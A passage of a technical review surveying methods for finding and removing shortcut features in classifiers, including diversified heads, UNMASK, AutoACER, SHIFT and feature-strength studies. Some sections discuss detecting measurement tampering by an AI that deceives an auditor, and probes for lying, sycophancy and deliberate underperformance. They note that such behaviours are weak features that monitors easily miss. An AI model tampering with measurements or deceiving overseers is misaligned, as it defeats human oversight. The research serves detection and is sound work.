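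This dataset has the same structure as the bird example. The intended feature is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the shortcut is whether all the measurements are positive. The two always agree on the 5,000 "trusted" examples, which are built from simple actions. Of the 20,000 "untrusted" examples, 10% have positive measurements but no diamond. A second dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system that has a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditor instead of making the money.

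ACE used the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data, with a lower bound of 0.1. The measurements are almost always positive when the diamond is present, so the features can disagree in only one direction, and the researchers trained the heads to disagree only in that direction. This also showed which head to choose, because the head that predicts "no diamond" on the selected examples is the one that detects whether the diamond is present.

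Roger and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to a random example with a real diamond than to a random example with false measurements, where chance is 0.5. The best method on both datasets was one they call probing for evidence of tamper. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, which may be a sign of failed tampering. The probe then also responds to successful tampering.

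In Daniels and colleagues' tests, this probe scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE did worse than the probe but much better than two simple baselines, one of which trained a classifier only on trusted examples. DivDis scored between ACE and the baselines, and was furthest behind ACE on the stories. Roger and colleagues had reported lower scores for the same probe, 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the underlying networks explain the gap, and warn against comparing scores across the two papers.

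ACE did not use the untrusted measurements, whereas the probe depends on them. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could therefore be useful against a system skilled enough never to leave signs of failed tampering. Their experiment did not test this directly. Roger and colleagues' other two datasets, about the properties of texts and the correctness of functions, would have been a closer test because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in them.

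Daniels and colleagues also left out another earlier method, probing after concept erasure. It deletes the direction that separates examples with all-positive measurements from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. On the stories, this method did somewhat worse than probing for evidence of tamper.

### Disagreement over irrelevant features

Even with a correct lower bound, the two heads may disagree based on an irrelevant feature, much as Pagliardini and colleagues described for D-BAT. For example, if some target photographs come from a different camera, one head could change its answer whenever it detects that camera and still label every source example correctly.

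The risk is greater when target and source data differ in several ways. In the diamond dataset, the untrusted examples contain unfamiliar and more complicated code as well as tampering, so the heads could disagree about the wrong examples. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for differences between the source and target representations, but this penalty could also hide the features that make mismatched examples recognisable.

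Only ACE's developers appear to have tested it so far. The closest related work from 2026, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues), studies methods that adjust a trained network to unlabelled images after deployment, usually by making its predictions more confident. In five runs of one such method on blurred images with different random seeds, the network's final confidence was almost the same, but its accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Confidence on unlabelled data is therefore not enough to identify a good classifier, just as source labels are not enough when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label.

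Shamsi and colleagues keep several copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it, and train the copies to differ. Their most effective technique makes the copies sensitive to different changes in the input. Averaging the copies' predictions raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on images with a mixture of corruptions such as blur and noise. According to Benoit and colleagues, earlier methods that encouraged different sensitivities on training examples did much worse than DivDis and D-BAT when the shortcut and label were completely or almost completely correlated.

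Averaging suits that task because every copy is trained to recognise the same objects. It would not work for ACE's two heads. If one head assigns a 100% probability that a duck in a forest is a waterbird and the other assigns a 100% probability that it is a landbird, their average is 50% for each class.

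## Finding the shortcut in the text or the network, then deleting it

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE give a person several classifiers to choose from but do not identify the feature each one uses. The methods in this section first identify the shortcut, then remove it from the text or from the network's internal calculations. They rely on statistical estimates, a language model or a person to decide which features are irrelevant.

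### Telling "Spielberg" from "refreshing"

Film reviews that mention the director Steven Spielberg tend to be positive, so a classifier can learn to treat his name as praise. Wang and Culotta (2020) developed a way to detect such words in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They started with logistic regression on word counts, which gives every word a weight. The weights alone do not separate shortcuts from real signs of opinion. In their film review data, "seagal", the surname of the action-film actor Steven Seagal, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

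They therefore estimate whether replacing a word would change the label, by looking for similar sentences in the existing data:

1. Take a sentence that contains the word, and keep up to five words on either side of it.
2. Among the sentences without the word, find the most similar context, using vectors from BERT.
3. Subtract the matched sentence's label from the original sentence's label, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1.
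4. Average the differences over all sentences that contain the word.

For a word $w$ that appears in $N$ sentences, the result is

$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,\ni\,w}\left(y_s-y_{s^*}\right)$$

where $s^*$ is the match for sentence $s$. This is an estimate of the word's average treatment effect, a term from medical trials for the average difference that a treatment makes. A positive sentence with "refreshing to see" matched a negative one with "rare to see", a difference of 2. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one about a director called Kevin, a difference of 0.

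Suppose "refreshing" and "spielberg" each appear in ten sentences, nine of them positive. If seven of the ten matches for "refreshing" are negative, its estimated effect is $(8+4)/10=1.2$. If two of the ten matches for "spielberg" are negative, its estimated effect is $(8-6)/10=0.2$.

The estimate is unreliable when the closest match is not very similar, as often happens with rare words. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine, using the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and related measures. For each of four datasets, two of reviews and two of online comments, annotators labelled between 113 and 264 words as training examples. The word classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, and from 0.70 to 0.74 when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. On film reviews, it gave the similarity of the matches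 more weight than the estimated effect.

They then deleted words from the review classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where the spurious words pointed to the wrong label, the AUROC rose by up to 0.20 for film reviews and 0.30 for Kindle book reviews. On sentences where those words pointed to the right label, it fell by about 0.20. These sentences were more common, so the overall score fell.

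This approach needs examples in which the word appears without its usual label, or the label without the word. If every positive review mentioned Spielberg and no negative one did, every match for a Spielberg sentence would be negative. His name would then have an estimated effect of 2, the highest possible value, and would look like the most genuine word in the data.

### Deleting, masking and rewriting

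Researchers can delete a word from a text or mask it, which means replacing it with a neutral placeholder so that the other words keep their positions. They can do either to the training texts, so that the classifier cannot learn the word, or to the test texts, to measure how much the classifier relies on it. In their test texts, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues masked the most typical words for each native language. Both methods discard any legitimate information in the word. "Joke", for example, can describe a funny film or dismiss a bad one.

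Counterfactual rewriting changes the shortcut and keeps the correct label. An editor or a language model could replace "Spielberg" with another director's name and leave the opinion unchanged. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the two versions measures its reliance on the name. Adding the rewritten texts to the training data, with their original labels, also weakens the correlation between the name and the label.

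Training on rewritten texts does not always reduce reliance on the shortcut. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) tested this method on classifying the sentiment of tweets, using GPT-3 to change signs of the writer's race. The method had the best average accuracy across groups of all those they compared. But changing the signs of race affected the resulting classifier's output more than it affected the output of a classifier trained the standard way.

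Age is harder to remove than a director's name because many weak clues reveal it. Suppose a text contains 20 independent clues, each of which multiplies the odds of a young author by 1.2. Together they raise the odds from 1:1 to about 38:1, and deleting five leaves odds of about 15:1. In logistic regression, each clue would have a weight of about 0.18. Wang and Culotta examined only words with weights above 0.7 or 1.0, depending on the dataset, so they would have missed all 20.

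Some clues, such as a missing full stop, are not words, so there is nothing to delete. Rewriting the text could in principle change all the clues at once, but turning a student's tweet about homework into one that a 50-year-old might write could also change the subject and the sentiment. The label would then be unreliable, and a change in the classifier's output could have many causes.

### UNMASK: proposing patterns and testing them

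Wang and Culotta's method considers one word at a time and needs people to label some words. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, replaced both with language models that propose and test more complicated patterns. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
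2. Language models check and repair the code, and the method merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. A statistical test finds the patterns that occur unusually often with one label. The association has to hold again on separate examples, and the method keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits.
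5. The classifier under test reads both versions. If removing the pattern lowers its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

The last two steps matter because a classifier may not use every correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs. RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but more pretraining. The first step produced 625 proposals, and 172 remained after the second.

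The table shows the final ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, and coverage is the share of that label's examples that contain the pattern. The change in probability is averaged over three random seeds and appears to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
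|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailed | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailed | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words are shared | entailed | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradictory | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | both |
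| Negation in the second sentence | contradictory | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradictory | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradictory | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradictory | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
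| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradictory | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same for all three seeds of each network. The method also found the negation shortcut that Sagawa and colleagues had used to define MultiNLI's groups, without any prior information about negation.

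The strength of a correlation in the data poorly predicted its effect on the classifier. Removing the pattern of more than two shared words had the largest effect, although only 39% of the pairs with that pattern were entailed, slightly more than the third expected by chance. The pattern with the largest odds ratio had no statistically significant effect on either network. However, that test used only 27 edited examples and had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the networks may still use this pattern.

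The three effects for word overlap, which range from 11 to 15 points, should not be added together because the patterns often occur in the same sentence pair. When they do, GPT-4o removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes. An edit can also change something else in the sentence. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on film reviews as a control. The statistical stage selected words such as "superb" and "terrible", but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test had a significant effect on BERT. They consider this the correct result, because a sentiment classifier should use such words as evidence. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the edited reviews presumably still contained other words of praise or criticism.

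### Retraining with the patterns as group labels

Once a pattern is written as code, it can label the whole training set automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava used these labels in place of human group labels for several methods from earlier sections, and tested the MultiNLI classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

The best method on HANS was a form of product of experts. A small model predicts the label from the patterns alone, and training combines its predictions with the main network's, so the main network gains little by learning what the patterns already predict. The method also gives extra weight to examples whose pattern and label occur together less often. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. The HANS result varied by 4.4 points between seeds, so the size of the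 gain is uncertain. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

Refitting only BERT's head, as in DFR, lowered its MultiNLI score by 3.4 points without making the network more robust, and erasing the patterns with LEACE lowered the score by about 15 points. On CivilComments, DFR was the best method. UNMASK found ten patterns there. Six contained words for groups such as Muslims or Black people, and together these six covered all the groups that annotators had labelled except men and women. DFR with these patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare these results with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported using human labels.

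They also compared different ways of finding the patterns, with BERT and DFR in every case:

| Source of the group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 92.6% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% ± 6.9 | 90.4% |
| Single words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2% ± 0.9 | 90.5% |
| A language model's proposals, untested | 65.1% ± 4.2 | 89.7% |
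| UNMASK | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 91.0% |

Single words and a statistical test were enough to get most of the gain over standard training. UNMASK's lead also depended on the removal method. With product of experts, UNMASK scored 66.0%, below the 69.3% from single words, because its classifier missed more of the toxic comments about the groups it was meant to protect.

Every pattern has to fit in a line of code that returns true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes style and topic, so UNMASK could find a rule such as "the tweet contains 'lol'" but not the overall impression that a young person wrote it.

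### Cues that are partly legitimate: AutoACER

One of the ten CivilComments patterns was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of all. But an insult is surely part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. If a cue is evidence of the label but less important than it appears in the training data, a method that has to classify it as a shortcut or not will make a mistake either way.

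AutoACER, the method that Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma propose, avoids this choice by limiting each attribute's influence to its estimated causal effect on the label. For an attribute $a$ with values 0 and 1, the effect is

$$T_a=P(y=1\mid do(a=1))-P(y=1\mid do(a=0))$$

where $do(a=1)$ means that someone sets the attribute to 1 and leaves everything else alone. During training, the method compares the classifier's output $f$ on each text $x$ with its output on a rewritten text $x'$ in which the attribute has changed. It adds a penalty for any difference between the classifier's response and the estimated effect:

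$$\left[\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)-T_a\right]^2$$

Suppose an insult really raises the probability that a comment is toxic by 0.4, but the classifier's output rises by 0.7 when the insult is present. The penalty is $0.3^2=0.09$, and it would be zero if the output rose by 0.4. For an attribute with no effect, such as the author's race in a sentiment task, the penalty is zero only if the output does not change.

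The difficulty is estimating the effect. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma prove that the data can determine it if the label depends only on the text, as it does when annotators see nothing else, and if researchers can produce texts with the attribute changed. If an unobserved factor influences both the attribute and the label, the data may not determine the effect.

Estimates from finite data were also poor when the correlation was strong. The true effect of race on the sentiment of a tweet should be zero. The main estimator gave 0.02 when race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, 0.12 when they agreed in 70% of tweets, and 0.37 when they agreed in 99%. In the last case, the penalty would train the classifier so that race changes its output by 0.37.

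A theorem suggests why the method may still help. It assumes a linear classifier on a fixed representation with separate coordinates for each attribute, and replaces the penalty above with one on each attribute's weights, multiplied by $1/|T_a|$. An attribute with an estimated effect of 0.8 then has a multiplier of 1.25, and one with 0.37 has 2.7. The estimates can be wrong as long as genuine attributes have sufficiently larger estimated effects than spurious ones, because the classifier then reaches a lower loss by using the genuine attributes.

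AutoACER was tested on artificial sentences, on handwritten digits with rotation as the shortcut, and on the tweets. The tests measured how much a classifier's output changed when only the shortcut changed. On the digits and tweets, AutoACER's classifier responded least at every level of correlation, and its accuracy was similar to that of standard training. On the artificial sentences, it was also more accurate than the other methods. The strongest correlation tested was 99%, so the results do not cover complete correlation. The method also needs attribute labels for the training texts and a reliable way to rewrite them.

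### SHIFT: switching off features inside the network

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for classifiers built on a language model. A person inspects the internal features that drive the classifier's decisions and switches off those unrelated to the task. SHIFT needs no labels for the shortcut and can work even when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the class label in the training data.

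The individual units of a network, its neurons, are usually hard to inspect because each one responds to several unrelated things. SHIFT therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal vectors as combinations of simpler parts. For a vector $x$,

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activity, which is zero or positive. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training makes this error small while keeping most activities at zero for any one input. The autoencoder for the smaller of the two language models had 64 times as many features as the vector had coordinates. Because there are so many features and so few are active at once, a single feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as words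 associated with women.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, and rank the features by their effect on its predictions.
2. Have a person inspect each high-ranking feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the activity of every irrelevant feature to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the head on the same training data with those features switched off.

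The ranking measures how much the loss $\ell$ changes when a feature's activity falls to zero. Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the change from the gradient:

$$\Delta\ell\approx-f_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_i}$$

If a feature has an activity of 3, and one more unit would lower the loss by 0.2, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. In the early layers, the gradient at a single point can be misleading, so the method averages the gradient over ten points between the current activity and zero.

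A person judges a feature by reading the passages in a large collection of text that activate it most, and the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. If the classifier predicts professions, a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is irrelevant, but one that responds to hospitals is relevant.

### The Bias in Bios test

Bias in Bios is a collection of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession, then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The language models were Pythia-70M (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (over 2 billion).

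The ranking gave 67 important features for Pythia, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 for Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. In the table, "gender" is the share of biographies for which the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
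|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Neurons off, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features off, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
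| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, head retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with a retrained head worked almost as well as training on balanced data, which requires biographies of male nurses and female professors. The retraining used the original biographies, in which gender predicted profession perfectly, but it did not bring the shortcut back because the head no longer had access to most of the gender information. Retraining helped Gemma most, because switching off 43 features had also damaged its ability to recognise professions.

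The comparison with neurons supports the use of sparse features. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they chose which to remove using gender labels from the balanced data. This did much worse than SHIFT because the neurons that carried gender also carried profession. The strongest alternative was the concept bottleneck, which classifies a biography only by its similarity to a list of concepts. On Gemma, it did better than SHIFT did without retraining.

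The researchers knew the shortcut was gender when they judged the features, so the test shows that people can pick out the features for a known shortcut. It is weaker evidence that they would notice an unexpected one.

### Is SHIFT more than word deletion?

Biographies reveal gender mainly through a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". A 2025 post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, tested whether deleting these words would be enough to remove the bias. A classifier on Pythia-70M, trained on the same kind of biased data with pronouns and gendered titles deleted, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with a retrained head. This classifier used vectors from an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues had. At their layer, word deletion reached only 86.5% accuracy.

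The post also repeated SHIFT on Pythia with only some of the 55 features switched off:

| Features switched off | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 that represent individual words, before the first layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

Features that do little more than recognise particular words were enough to get most of the benefit. On this task, SHIFT may work mainly as an indirect form of word deletion, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. The Gemma result is some evidence against this, because SHIFT with retraining reached 92.9% in the worst group even though the autoencoders did not cover the word-level stage. But features in later layers may still respond mostly to "she" and "he". A better test would use a shortcut that deleting a list of words cannot remove.

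With SHIFT, a person inspecting features could discover that gender is the problem, an advantage this comparison leaves out. Someone who deletes gendered words must already know that.

### Automated judging and later benchmarks

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They gave the model five passages and five promoted words for each feature, and it scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Its scores agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on new features could be lower, because they had refined the instructions by studying cases where the model disagreed with their own labels for 60 examples. The model often gave a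 score of 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related.

Better autoencoders made SHIFT simpler. On the professor and nurse biographies with Pythia, SHIFT raised accuracy from 59% to 90% using a single TopK autoencoder, a newer type. With the older type, it had reached 88% using autoencoders at many places in the network.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that a classifier does not always learn the shortcut. Their Gemma-2-2B classifier, trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, matched profession in 86% of balanced biographies and gender in only 64%. Marks and colleagues had found the opposite with the same language model. The result depended on training settings such as batch size, and with large batches the classifier hardly used gender. For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task and removed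 profession to improve gender prediction, raising its accuracy to 83%. This fairly tests whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but the original classifier had little harmful reliance on gender to remove.

They extended the test to Amazon reviews, with product category and sentiment as the two concepts, and found similar differences between types of autoencoder. To compare results across tasks, they used the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

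$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies before and after switching features off, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For SHIFT on Pythia without retraining, Marks and colleagues' figures give $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)=0.86$.

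*SAEBench* (2025) made this score part of a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. It selects features with a probe to avoid the cost and possible bias of using a language model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reran SHIFT with autoencoders specialised in rare concepts, and also chose features by their measured effect on predictions of gender. *Aligned Training* (2026) used the benchmark to show that a new training method for autoencoders separated concepts better than the standard one on Pythia-160M.

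These tests measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates two concepts when labels for the shortcut are available. They do not test the step that made SHIFT useful without such labels, where a person inspects an unlabelled feature and recognises that it should not affect the classification.

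## Telling a language model which feature to use

SHIFT needs a person to recognise irrelevant features inside a network. If the classifier is a language model, a person could instead name the intended feature in the prompt. A 2026 study of "feature strength" tested this on hundreds of pairs of perfectly correlated text features. It first measured which feature a classifier learns without being told which one to use.

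### Spanish code and English prose

Suppose someone wants to tell computer code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Two features with two values each make four combinations:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

A model that classifies by language labels Spanish prose X, and one that looks for code labels it Y. In this case, the finetuned model classified by language.

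The researchers repeated the test with 37 features, such as tone, sentence length, lying and the presence of an emoji. They could build all four combinations of the two features for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each pair both ways round (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features.

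Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers turned it into a classifier in two main ways. They either finetuned all its weights so that it answered "X" or "Y" after reading the passage, or left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its internal vectors, averaged over the passage.

### A rating for each feature

To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, the researchers took the log-odds that the classifier gave to $A$'s label over $B$'s, and averaged them over the two test combinations. The result $d_{AB}$ is positive if the classifier follows $A$. They then gave every feature a strength $s$, chosen so that the differences fit the measured margins as closely as possible:

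$$d_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$$

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the predicted margin would be 5, or odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of the label that fits the language.

To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the others and predicted the missing result.

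| | Finetuning | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variation in the margin explained ($R^2$) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, $A$ also beats $C$ | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Each left-out pair consisted of features that had already been tested against many others. The scores can therefore predict the result of a new pairing of features already measured, but not the strength of an unmeasured feature. The rankings were similar in four other language models with up to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations to the original of 0.98 to 0.99 for probing and 0.82 to 0.92 for finetuning.

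A single strength score per feature does not fully determine which feature a model learns. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The researchers found several such reversals, almost all in finetuned models, and could not explain them. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of finetuning runs produced models that learned neither and gave almost every passage the same label.

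### Lying is a weak feature

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("h0u53" for "house"), were among the strongest features, and both affect the whole passage. The weakest features included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI.

This makes such behaviour harder to detect. Developers may have no natural examples of a model deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance, and so produce some with a special procedure. If that procedure leaves traces in the text, a classifier will probably learn the traces.

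Making the lies more blatant helped only a little. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, a test passage explained in a flat tone that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Every sentence was false, but the classifier still classified it by tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. Across the features that could be exaggerated, intensifying the losing feature moved finetuned models towards it by 3.7 in log-odds and probes by only 0.22, compared with margins of 5 to 20 or more in clear contests. The change reversed 58% of near-ties in finetuning, but only one of the 663 probe contests.

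For probes, a short calculation shows why the stronger feature wins. Suppose feature $A$ moves the average vector by $+u_A$ or $-u_A$ from a midpoint, and feature $B$ moves it by $+u_B$ or $-u_B$. The two training classes then lie at $u_A+u_B$ and $-u_A-u_B$, and a simple linear probe points along the line between them. A test passage on which the features disagree lies at $u_A-u_B$, so its score is proportional to

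$$(u_A+u_B)\cdot(u_A-u_B)=\|u_A\|^2-\|u_B\|^2$$

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the vector further. If language moves it by 3 and code by 2, the score is $9-4=5$ in favour of language. This account fitted the measured strengths well for probes but much less well for finetuned models. Finetuned models relied more on small planted marks, such as a random string of characters, than the marks' effect on the average vector would suggest. The simplicity bias described in the first section may play a part, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

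Ordinary safety datasets provide similar evidence. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but they recognised at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not in their training data. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased some of these versions, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

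### Naming the intended feature

As a remedy, the feature-strength study placed an instruction before each passage. To make a model learn to classify texts by how many figures they contain, for example, the prompt described that feature and told the model to use it, "ignoring every other property of the text". The study compared the results with those of a neutral prompt of the same form.

Researchers ran 1,326 tests in which the prompt named each feature of each pair in turn. In the large majority, naming a feature moved the finetuned model towards it. Naming also usually helped when the model had favoured the other feature, which is the case that matters in practice. For example, a classifier told to separate code from prose did so, although language is the stronger feature. But the model relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when the prompt named them. The researchers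 suggest that these features had little room to improve.

Probe results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage. The researchers conclude that naming a feature changes the model's answer but not how it represents the passage. The calculation above makes this plausible. Every passage in both classes follows the same instruction, so the instruction can help a probe only if it makes the model represent the named feature more strongly or the other feature more weakly.

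The results were better on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Before any naming, all the safety-related features were stronger in finetuning than in the small model, harmful advice by a lot and the others by less. Naming the feature to use then worked well for all of them, including lying. Probes again improved less. A developer who cannot remove a correlation from the training data may therefore do better to finetune a large model with a clear instruction than to train a probe.

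Instructions can strongly affect a probe if they differ between the classes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes to classify whether a model had received an honest or a dishonest instruction before the same factual statements. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. In one test of lying under pressure, a pair of instructions about that kind of lie raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. These instructions determine how the two training classes differ, whereas naming a feature leaves that difference unchanged.

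### Earlier and opposite uses of the prompt

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, had run a similar test on GPT-3 without changing its weights. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, such as positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so that either of two features (here, sentiment or topic) could explain the labels. They then asked GPT-3 to label texts where the two features disagreed. The table shows how much an instruction naming a feature raised the share of answers that followed that feature.

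| Feature named | Original GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's usual one, such as toxicity | +1.6 points | +12.2 points |
| An alternative, such as length or topic | −2.4 points | +24.2 points |

The largest gain raised the share from 30.5% to 54.7%, barely above chance. Instructions worked least well when the model already strongly preferred another feature. For instance, it kept classifying reviews by sentiment when instructed to use punctuation.

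Naming the shortcut in training prompts can also reduce a model's reliance on it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The training reviews that mentioned ambience were all rated 3 or 4, and the others were all rated 0 to 2. The training prompts included an instruction to expect higher ratings for reviews about ambience, and the test prompts omitted it. This is meant to teach the model to use the shortcut only when told to.

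On test reviews with the correlation reversed, the best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food, did much worse. Instructing the model only at test time to rate reviews regardless of category made little difference. The method requires knowing the shortcut in advance, while naming the intended feature requires only a clear description of the task. As a side effect of the method, the trained model relied on ambience more than before when prompted to.

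### When a few examples break the correlation

The feature-strength researchers also tried adding labelled examples of the missing combinations. The result depended on the number of these examples rather than their share of the training data.

A stronger version added one whole missing combination, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, and tested the classifier on the other, English code. This moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 on the log-odds scale, and the classifier got the last combination right in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7. Most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours, so the added data helped least with the features that needed it most. It also had almost no effect when the shortcut was leetspeak.

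### Doubts about the study

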